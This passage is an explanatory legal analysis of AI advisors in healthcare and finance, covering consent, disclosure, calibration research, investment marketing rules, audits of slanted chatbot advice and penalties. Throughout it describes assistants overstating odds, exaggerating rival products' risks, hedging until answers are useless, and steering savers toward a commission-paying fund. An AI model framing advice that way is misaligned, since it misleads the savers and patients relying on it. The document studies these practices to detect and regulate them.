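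The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, whether a clinician or a patient uses it. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which usually means an outside body must assess it before sale. It is class III, the strictest class, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as a choice about lung cancer could. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing this classification. The regulation also bans misleading claims about a device's purpose, safety and performance. This ban would stop a company from exaggerating how good its chatbot is, but probably not from describing surgery only in terms of survival.

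A chatbot's answer can still affect what a doctor must say later. If a patient brings a printout of the answer and asks about deaths during surgery, the doctor knows that the risk matters to them, so it is material under *Montgomery*. In the US, *Canterbury* excuses doctors from discussing hazards the patient has already discovered. A doctor who relied on this exception would first need to find out what the chatbot wrote and whether the patient had understood it.

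### Must the doctor disclose that AI was involved?

Informed-consent cases concern the risks of a treatment, and using AI to draft a list of options is not one of those risks. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that US doctrine mostly does not require doctors to disclose that AI helped them reach a recommendation. A court might decide otherwise if the system was known to perform badly for patients like the one being treated, since a reasonable patient would want to know that.

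In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal financial and research interests that may affect their medical judgment. This duty would cover a doctor who earned a fee whenever the AI assistant's recommendation led to surgery. The duty applies less clearly if the surgical equipment maker pays the software company and the doctor doesn't know.

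Some legislatures have imposed a duty to disclose AI directly:

- *Texas* has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations, and to review what it produces. A second law, in force since January 2026, requires healthcare providers to disclose AI used in a patient's care, normally by the day treatment begins.
- *California* has required clinics and doctors' offices since January 2025 to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.
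- *The EU's AI Act* requires chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not extend that particular duty to a doctor who reads an AI's suggestions and then speaks to the patient in person.

The UK has no equivalent statute for medical care, so the question depends mainly on *Montgomery* and data protection law. California's exception relies on a reviewer to catch problems in a message. A reviewer may well notice an invented drug or a wrong dose. But a message can describe surgery by its survival rate and leave out radiotherapy without containing any error for the reviewer to correct. Once a doctor has approved that message, the patient need not be told that AI wrote it.

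## How certain may an AI advisor sound about a risk?

A business's AI advisor may sound only as certain as the evidence allows. "B will almost certainly beat cash" would probably be unlawful in the EU, the UK and the US, because B fails to beat cash in one year out of five. Investment firms face stricter rules on how prominently they mention risks and whether they may make forecasts. Sounding too unsure is much less regulated, although it can also lead a saver to a bad choice.

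### What calibration means

An advisor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 statements it makes at 80% confidence, about 80 should prove true. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and if 95 do, it is underconfident. A single result is very weak evidence of calibration. If an advisor says an investment will "almost certainly" gain 10% next year and it does, that doesn't show that "almost certainly" was a fair description of its chances.

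Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows the score an advisor can expect for three statements about B.

| Stated chance that B gains | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 |
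| 95% | 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825 |

No other number gets a better Brier score than the true 80%. Giving B a 50% chance scores worse than calling it nearly certain. The Brier score penalises an overestimate as much as an equally large underestimate, but someone saving for a house deposit may mind one more than the other.

An AI advisor can exaggerate a product's chances, for example by saying it will "almost certainly" do well. It can also be too sure of its own answer, for instance if it misreads a fund's documents and states the wrong odds without hesitation. Nearly all research on overconfidence in AI models concerns their confidence in their own answers, so it is only indirect evidence of how they describe a fund's risk.

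### How sure people think the model is

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the US a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

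The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did. Given one right and one wrong answer, a model had assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75–78% of the time. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

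Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. The researchers simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed, and the gap between people's confidence and the model's narrowed considerably. People's own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to correct it. However, in a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on medical questions, people were more accurate when the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", because they agreed with the AI less often.

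Models also use words like these differently from how people understand them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0% through "toss-up" at 50% to "definite" at 99%. They found that models often say "possible" when they are much more confident than a human reader would assume. They propose using a model's past answers to estimate how often it is right when it uses each phrase. If an operator found that its assistant was right only 70% of the time when it said "very likely", the operator could change the wording.

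Giving a number avoids the ambiguity, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise figure too much even when a model is well calibrated overall.

### How well 2026 models judge their own answers

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence that matches the odds. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, at 0.367. Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones of the same generation,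 so a bank that picks a small model to save money may get an assistant that sounds overconfident.

Newer models were also better calibrated when tested on spotting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident, one of them by 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

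A model that succeeds at one task may fail at another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models on a short chart-reading quiz and on a harder task, finding answers in a folder of invented financial documents. The table covers the five models tested on both.

| Model | Stated confidence on charts | Correct on charts | Correct in the full folder |
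|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | 67.5% |

Only Gemini was clearly overconfident about the charts. Sánchez reports that in the folder test, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Searching hundreds of fund documents is much closer to the folder test, so a good quiz result would be poor evidence that a saver can rely on the assistant's confidence when it does that work.

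### The disappearing medical disclaimer

An assistant can attach a general warning instead of expressing doubt about a particular answer. Models have largely stopped attaching such warnings to medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model wrote that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

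The rate of disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. "See your doctor" did not count as a disclaimer, so many answers without one may still have sent people to a doctor. The researchers used the models directly rather than through consumer apps, which may display a notice beside the chat.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The adaptation is more useful than the blanket requirement, because patients can't tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one if the same disclaimer appears under both. Across medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers. That would be reasonable if they reserved disclaimers for the cases that were difficult for them, but a disclaimer rate near zero means that few of those cases could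 have had one.

### Rules for investments

Article 44 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) covers everything an investment firm writes to clients and potential clients, so it applies to a bank's assistant even when the assistant recommends nothing. If the assistant mentions a benefit of an investment, it must also give "a fair and prominent indication of any relevant risks". The warning must be in type at least as large as most of the text. In a chat window all the text is usually the same size, so prominence depends mainly on where the warning appears and how much other text surrounds it.

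Comparisons must be fair and balanced, and must include their sources and key assumptions. Forecasts have further conditions:

- The assumptions must be reasonable and supported by objective data.
- The forecast must include both good and bad market conditions.
- If the figures are before fees, the firm must disclose the effect of the fees.
- A prominent warning must explain that forecasts are not a reliable indicator of future performance.

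These conditions also apply to the 80% figure. The saver's example gives the odds, but nobody knows a real fund's chance of gaining next year. An assistant needs data to support a figure like "80%", because without data it is presenting a guess as a precise estimate.

The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and the FCA's handbook also requires firms' communications to be fair, clear and not misleading. Fund managers have a similar duty under EU law. ESMA notes that their marketing must describe risks and rewards equally prominently, which should help if an assistant copies from a fund's brochure.

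EU law also requires a standard document of up to three pages for funds and other packaged investments sold to ordinary investors. It rates the product's risk from 1 to 7 and shows what an investor might get back in stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. The document for B would therefore show 9,000 as well as 11,000. It would not have to state how likely each result is, so an assistant that writes "almost certainly" adds a likelihood that the document need not give. Marketing may not contradict the document or play down its importance. The UK is replacing the document with a more flexible product summary.

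US brokers must follow Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates them under the SEC's supervision. Their communications must be fair and balanced and treat risks and benefits evenly. They may not predict performance or make any "exaggerated or unwarranted claim, opinion or forecast" (quoted in Carlton Fields' *FINRA Proposes to Permit Performance Projections and Targeted Returns*). FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to AI-generated communications as they do to any others.

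The ban on predictions also covers honest forecasts. "B has an 80% chance of gaining 10%" is better calibrated than "B will almost certainly beat cash", but both predict performance. A broker's AI assistant could give the odds under an exception for interactive tools that show the likelihood of different investment results, if it also explained its method and limits.

In October 2026 the SEC approved another exception, for projected performance and target returns. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, sets out three conditions. The firm must have written policies to make sure the projection is relevant to its audience's likely finances and aims. It must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where the figures came from. FINRA dropped an express requirement that projections have a reasonable basis, but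 the rule's general standards on content still apply.

The new exception would rarely help an assistant open to every saver, because FINRA generally does not allow these projections in communications aimed at the general public. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance* reports that state securities regulators had still asked for stronger safeguards, wanting firms' policies to ensure that retail investors who received projections had the expertise and resources to understand the risks.

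### Evidence for other claims

Outside investment law, the main constraint on confident claims is the need for evidence. In the US, the FTC treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim. The evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting proof, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Health claims generally need scientific evidence. A company that claims a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", must have at least that much.

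The FTC applied this rule to a claim about an AI tool's accuracy in 2025. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general content. The FTC's order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

A rule about prior evidence is harder to apply to a sentence that a model composes on the spot, because nobody at the bank has seen it beforehand. The sensible reading is that the bank must have evidence for the kinds of claim its assistant makes. The bank could give the assistant checked figures for each product, tell it which words to use for which probabilities, and test whether it follows the instruction. An 80% estimate in the bank's files would support "probably" but not "almost certainly".

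Under Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), courts and authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. A bank could therefore look for evidence after its AI assistant had made a claim, which would be too late in the US. The UK advertising industry's own code is closer to the US rule because it requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim.

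"Almost certainly" describes B's chances, and the bank has or should have information about them. The bank would therefore have only a weak argument that the phrase is an opinion about the future and cannot be proved.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

In June 2025 the AGCM, the Italian authority that fined Compass Banca, opened an investigation into whether the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about "hallucinations", false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on "Hallucinations"* reports that the AGCM suspected an unfair commercial practice under the Italian Consumer Code.

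According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek had displayed only a general notice that users were dealing with an AI and that its replies were "for reference only". The notice was not in Italian. DeepSeek argued that no known method eliminates hallucinations, and that it had met its duty of care by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources.

The AGCM closed the case on 16 December 2025 after accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek:

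- A permanent banner in Italian below the chat box, with the text "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies".
- Another banner inside the conversation when users ask about sensitive subjects, including law, medicine and finance.
- Italian terms and conditions, and a warning on the registration page.
- Technical work to reduce hallucinations, through better training data, further training and access to reliable sources.

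PPC Land reports that the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) called the technical work "an experiment in self-correction for AI models". DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments and 120 to report on them. In April, the AGCM announced that it had also closed cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI after accepting commitments (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). It did not find that any of the three companies had broken the law, so the cases show what the AGCM will accept but don't settle what the law requires.

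An Italian saver who asked DeepSeek about B would see the financial banner but would not learn from it that "almost certainly" meant 80%. The technical commitment could help the saver more, though the AGCM set no target for reducing errors.

### Should language models have a duty of truth?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that EU law imposes no general duty to tell the truth. They found only limited duties for particular sectors in human rights law, the AI Act, the DSA, product liability law and a proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. They are concerned about "careless speech", their term for answers that sound plausible and confident but contain errors, misleading references or bias. Each answer may do little damage, but they expect the errors to degrade shared knowledge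 over time.

Researchers propose a legal duty of truth for providers of both specialised and general AI models. The proposal draws on the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians, and on a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The researchers' suggested measures include fact checking and confidence scores (University of Oxford, 2024).

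DeepSeek's objection in Italy, that nobody can guarantee true answers, rules out a duty to be right every time but not a duty to take care. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes such a standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. An assistant that had the 80% figure would breach this standard by saying "B will almost certainly beat cash".

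Another objection is that someone has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship. In the US, the First Amendment would also be an obstacle, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. These concerns are serious for answers about history or politics but matter much less for statements about a fund's returns, and consumer law already requires businesses to be accurate about what they sell.

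A duty of truth would help the saver most when the assistant has no stake in B, because consumer law may not cover that assistant's answers. It would not help against "choosing A means giving up a likely 600", because that sentence is true.

### "B will almost certainly beat cash"

Readers would probably take "almost certainly" to mean about 95%. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" for chances of roughly 95% or more and "highly likely" for 80–90%. Their scale does not bind a consumer court, which would ask how an average saver understands the words.

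The difference can change which option a saver chooses. B has an 80% chance of gaining 10% and a 20% chance of losing 10%, so its expected gain is 6%. If those chances were 95% and 5%, its expected gain would be 9%. Consider a saver who pays in 10,000, measures gains and losses from that amount, and counts losses three times as heavily as gains. A is worth 400 to this saver, and B is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If the saver believed the 95% figure, they would value B at 0.95 × 1,000 − 3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 800 and switch from A to B.

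| Rule | Whom it binds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD and DMCC Act | Businesses promoting products to consumers | Misleading about B's risks and likely results |
| Section 5 | Businesses generally | Deceptive, and made without a reasonable basis |
| Article 44 | EU investment firms | Breach, because the forecast leaves out the bad year and the warning |
| Rule 2210 | US brokers | Breach, as a prediction and an unwarranted claim |

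The operator might call "almost certainly" obvious exaggeration, which the UCPD allows, but a probability given in reply to a question about savings does not read as exaggeration. A better defence would be that the same answer included the correct odds. A saver who reads "80%" and "almost certainly" together may trust the number, or may take the phrase as the advisor's explanation of what the number means. People who find probabilities difficult are quite likely to rely on the phrase, and they most need the explanation.

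The assistant could avoid the problem by saying "B beats cash in about four years out of five, and in the fifth you lose 1,000", which is no longer than many sales sentences. It would still need data to support the odds and, at an investment firm, would need to include the warning about forecasts. Whether it may then recommend B depends on suitability.

### Making a small risk sound large

An assistant designed to sell B can also exaggerate the danger of A. It might write, "Banks do fail, and you could lose your savings." If A is a covered deposit, EU guarantees protect up to €100,000 per person at each bank, so the saver is very unlikely to lose the €10,000. Leaving out the guarantee then makes the sentence misleading under the UCPD. An investment firm would also breach Article 44, which requires balanced comparisons. The FTC could call the same claim deceptive if the assistant left out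 US deposit insurance.

The EU and UK blacklists ban traders outright from making materially inaccurate claims about the risk to the personal security of consumers or their families if the consumer does not buy. This would cover an assistant that exaggerated the risk of local burglaries to sell an alarm. It probably doesn't cover claims about risks to savings, because losing money does not normally threaten anyone's personal security.

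Accurate words can also exaggerate a small risk. In 1995 UK health authorities warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later linked the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. "Doubled" was true, but women could not tell from it how small the risk remained. As with other accurate but slanted figures, informed-consent law would help little against an AI that made the same mistake. Consumer law would help more if the AI were selling an alternative.

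### Hedging until the answer is useless

Suppose the assistant answers, "B may rise or fall, past performance is no guide, and everyone's situation is different." This is true but doesn't help the saver choose. If the bank has the odds and the size of the loss, giving only caveats instead can be a misleading omission under the UCPD, provided it is likely to change an average saver's decision. If the assistant gives the figures but declines to recommend a product, it has probably done nothing wrong.

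The law therefore gives operators a reason to hedge, since an overconfident claim is much easier to challenge than an unhelpful one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that relying on AI too little can be as harmful as relying on it too much, but that researchers have studied underreliance less. A saver who could afford a bad year but leaves the money idle because the assistant was vague earns neither A's guaranteed 400 nor B's expected 600.

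An AI advisor should state some uncertainties plainly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice became almost entirely unwilling to withhold judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accurate answers helped only partly. If a saver asks where interest rates will be in three years, "nobody can predict that reliably" is a better answer than a confident guess.

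Caveats are most suspicious when they fall on only one product, as they did on the rival books in the e-book trial. For example, an assistant might question whether A will keep up with inflation but state without any caveat that B "earns 6% on average". Article 44 requires investment firms to make balanced comparisons, so it covers this directly. Under general consumer law, an enforcer would have to rely on the overall presentation, and would have a stronger case if the assistant had also failed to mention that B could lose money.

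## How can slanted framing by a model be proved and punished?

An enforcer can prove that a model slants its answers by asking it the same question many times, with and without the suspected cause, and comparing the results. Many laws also require proof of an effect on consumers, harm or intent. Fines can reach 10% of turnover in the UK and 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. However, no regulator in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have punished a company for a model's accurate but slanted wording.

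### What one screenshot proves

One screenshot of a false answer can be enough, as a single wrong answer was in the CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015). Freeths' *Franchise Bulletin* (2015) notes that the loss in that case was small, because the customer paid two suppliers for only a short time. In the UK, the CMA can act only against practices that harm consumers' collective interests, but the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* states that a single act can do so. A saver's screenshot of "B will almost certainly beat cash" is therefore useful evidence if it is genuine and shows the rest of the conversation.

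A screenshot of a true but slanted answer proves much less. Suppose the assistant recommends B in 50% of its answers without an instruction to promote it, and in 58% with one. A recommendation of B is only 0.58 / 0.50 = 1.16 times as likely if the instruction exists. An investigator who initially saw a 50% chance of a hidden instruction should raise that estimate to about 54%.

Answers to the same question also vary a good deal. In September 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. Of all the products in two ChatGPT answers to the same question, only about 18% appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews, although inconsistent product names made all three figures lower than the true overlap. The framing also changed. For 27–40%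 of the questions, depending on the system, the three answers differed on whether they called any product "best".

The researchers used new, logged-out sessions, so these differences did not come from users' chat histories. Answers may vary even more when an assistant remembers its users. A private chat also leaves no public copy for a regulator to find, unlike a poster or a television advertisement.

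### The same question 2,000 times

A bank could test its assistant by asking it "Where should I put €10,000 for a year?" 1,000 times with the commission instruction in the system prompt and 1,000 times without it.

| System prompt | Answers | Recommend B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the commission instruction | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |
| Without it | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The difference is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the bank repeated the test, is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 3.6 to 12.4 points. Zero is well outside this interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 answers of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval from about −6 to 22 points, which includes zero, so the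 test would not prove a difference.

The two versions must differ only in the instruction, with the same model, product list and settings. The bank should alternate between the versions so that an update affects both equally. It should also fix the number of runs in advance and store every reply, as Maier and colleagues did in their flight-booking tests. Otherwise a tester could stop as soon as the figures looked good.

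Asking one question 1,000 times shows only how the assistant answers that question. A better test would put 1,000 different descriptions of savers to both versions of the assistant. It would then compare the two answers for each saver, and its result would depend on the cases in which those answers differ.

The bank can also measure framing directly by comparing how often each version mentions B's possible loss, lists C beside B, or writes "almost certainly". A second model can do the counting if people check a sample of its labels.

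According to Cooley's *AI Agents and Consumer Law*, the CMA's guidance recommends A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system, to check whether an agent complies with consumer law. Companies already use A/B tests to find out which version sells more, but *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) argues that a sales test cannot distinguish an assistant that steers customers towards a poor match from one that finds them a better product. A compliance test therefore needs to compare the advice as well as the sales.

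An outsider cannot run the main test, because only the operator can remove the instruction. A researcher could instead describe two funds in the question and swap their names. If the assistant keeps recommending the bank's fund when it has worse terms, the name is affecting the advice. This swap would not show whether the cause was a commission, the model's training or the bank's reputation.

### What the test leaves open

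The 8-point difference proves that the instruction slants the advice. Most laws require something more.

| What a claimant or enforcer must prove | Where the law requires it | Value of the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| A payment affected the ranking | EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | Strong, alongside the commission contract |
| The practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision | UCPD and DMCC Act | Partial, because it shows what savers read but not what they did |
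| B did not suit the client | EU rules on investment advice | None, unless the test describes savers for whom B is clearly unsuitable |
| Significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely | AI Act ban on manipulation | None |
| The company intended the result | Texas's AI law | None by itself, though the instruction may show intention |
| The slant caused one saver's loss | Most private claims for damages | Weak |

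Measuring the effect on savers would take a randomised trial with real customers, like the one with e-book readers. Many companies already collect this kind of sales data, so an enforcer may only need to ask for it.

If the slant came from training, the enforcer can't isolate it by removing an instruction, and has to compare the assistant with another model or with a reasonable standard of advice. Emails in which staff discussed the slant and decided to keep it would be better evidence of purpose than any number of test runs.

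### Audits of real and simulated assistants

The audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues shows that popular assistants present similar advice differently. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, as in "my pick", in 79% of its answers that named a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. First-person recommendations may lead users to rely more on the answers, but the audit did not measure this or test whether advertisers had influenced the answers.

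It also casts doubt on tests run through an API, the connection that software developers use, which researchers often choose because it is cheaper and easier to control. When the same question went to the public website and the API a fraction of a second apart, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the websites they cited, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. The website and the API may have run different models, so the API itself may not be the cause. But a company could fairly object that an API test does not show what its customers read.

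Liu's audit tool compares a travel agent's commission-driven message with a plain factual one for the same traveller and package. In 143 such pairs, the commission-driven message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, a net 11 decisions. The travellers were simulated with an AI model and a fixed decision rule, and Liu chose cases where they were close to changing their minds. The factual message also contained no sales language, so the gap reflects sales language in general as well as the commission. The tool could help a company compare versions of its assistant, but the result does not show that 7.7% of real travellers would be misled.

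Regulators and consumer groups have run simpler tests. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters whose views matched particular parties. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time. This method would work for financial advice too. If the test saver needs the whole €10,000 for a house deposit, recommending B is plainly wrong, and the regulator can tell without seeing the system prompt. In a November 2025 test, the UK consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and found errors about money and consumer rights, but it measured accuracy rather than slant.

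### Who can obtain the records?

To recreate the answer a saver received in March, an investigator needs the system prompt, model version, product list and commission rates from that month. Operators change prompts often, and developers retire old models, so an investigator who waits may no longer be able to test the system the saver used.

No general rule requires operators to keep all of these records. The AI Act's logging duty covers only high-risk systems, which include tools that assess people's creditworthiness but not tools that compare savings products. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act.

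Financial firms have stricter record-keeping duties. Under MiFID II, an investment firm must record electronic communications intended to lead to a client's order, keep them for at least five years and give the client a copy on request. US brokers generally keep business communications for three years. These rules should cover a chat in which the saver considers buying B from the bank, but they may not cover the system prompt, which the saver never receives. Data protection law lets EU and UK savers request the personal data in their own chats from any operator, but this right may not cover the system prompt either.

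Regulators can demand internal documents. Just Food reports that the CMA can fine a company up to 1% of its global turnover for withholding information without a valid reason, concealing evidence or submitting false information. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets a court order a trader to prove a factual claim, as the UCPD does. Such an order would help against "almost certainly", but not against a true sentence about what the saver gives up by choosing A. In the US, the FTC can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots.

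The EU will soon have more information about ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which must meet additional duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these include independent audits, data access and transparency reports for its search function. Answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web may fall outside these duties, and a bank's own assistant certainly does.

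US courts can order very broad disclosure. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026. Such a sample could show how often an assistant recommended B, but not what it would have written without the instruction, unless the operator had added the instruction partway through the period sampled and changed nothing else.

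### Fines and orders

The maximum fines differ in size and in the turnover they are based on. The example in the table is an operator with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, of which €100 million comes from the EU countries affected.

| Law | Maximum fine | In the example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCC Act | £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | €100 million | In force |
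| UCPD, in coordinated cross-border cases | National law must allow at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected | At least €4 million | In force |
| DFA proposal, in cases the European Commission takes itself | 6% of worldwide turnover | €60 million | Proposed |
| AI Act, for prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | €70 million | In force |
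| Section 5 | Usually none for a first breach | None | In force |

The CMA can now impose fines without going to court. It sends the company a provisional notice with its reasons and the proposed amount, considers the reply, and then issues a final notice, which the company can appeal. It can also order compensation and a published correction. Cooley points out that fixing the assistant after a complaint does not excuse earlier breaches. The Consumers' Association, the body behind Which?, can ask a court to stop a practice but cannot ask for a fine.

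In the EU, the 6% fine is part of a proposal to let the Commission pursue large cross-border cases itself. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission can currently only coordinate such cases. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that national authorities would keep the 4% minimum, or €2 million where turnover figures are unavailable.

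The US relies more on orders. A company that breaches an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, but a first breach of Section 5 usually leads only to the order. Refunds have been harder to obtain since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its main route to court to recover consumers' money. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC must now win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which would be difficult if the wording was slanted but accurate. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement was possible because the FTC had also sued under the online subscriptions law, which allows penalties and refunds directly.

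To deter slanted framing, a fine must be large enough to outweigh the profit from cases that go undetected. Suppose an assistant advises 100,000 savers, the instruction produces 8,000 extra recommendations of B, and half of those savers buy it. At €100 commission per sale, the operator earns €400,000. If enforcers catch only one such operator in 20, the fine would have to exceed €8 million to make the slant unprofitable on average.

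### Can the saver get compensation?

EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices a remedy, such as compensation or ending the contract. Most US states also let consumers sue. The UK gives consumers private rights against misleading actions and aggressive practices, but not against omissions. These rights largely exclude financial services, so a UK saver would usually rely on the ombudsman.

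Causation is the main obstacle to a claim over slant. In the paired test, the assistant recommended B 580 times with the instruction and would have done so about 500 times without it. If the instruction never turned an answer away from B, it changed the recommendation in about 80 of the 580 cases, or 14%. Civil courts require a probability of more than 50%. The saver must also have lost money, and B earns more than A in four years out of five.

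A collective case avoids part of this problem. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, an approved consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. The directive applies to breaches of the UCPD and the AI Act, and courts must be able to order the company to disclose evidence. A paired test would be much more useful in such a case than in one saver's claim. An action for compensation would still have to identify which savers the slant harmed.

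US class actions face a similar difficulty, because every saver may have read a different answer. Lawyers could argue that the same system prompt was behind all the answers. Many companies' terms also require customers to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator. The UK allows opt-out class actions for breaches of competition law, but not for breaches of consumer law alone.

### Product liability and financial loss

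The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

None of this helps a saver who loses 1,000 on B, because the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and its preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. Because manufacturers are liable without fault, a wider rule could make a developer pay for every disappointing investment its model had recommended. Claims for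 financial loss therefore fall under contract law, consumer law and national rules on negligence.

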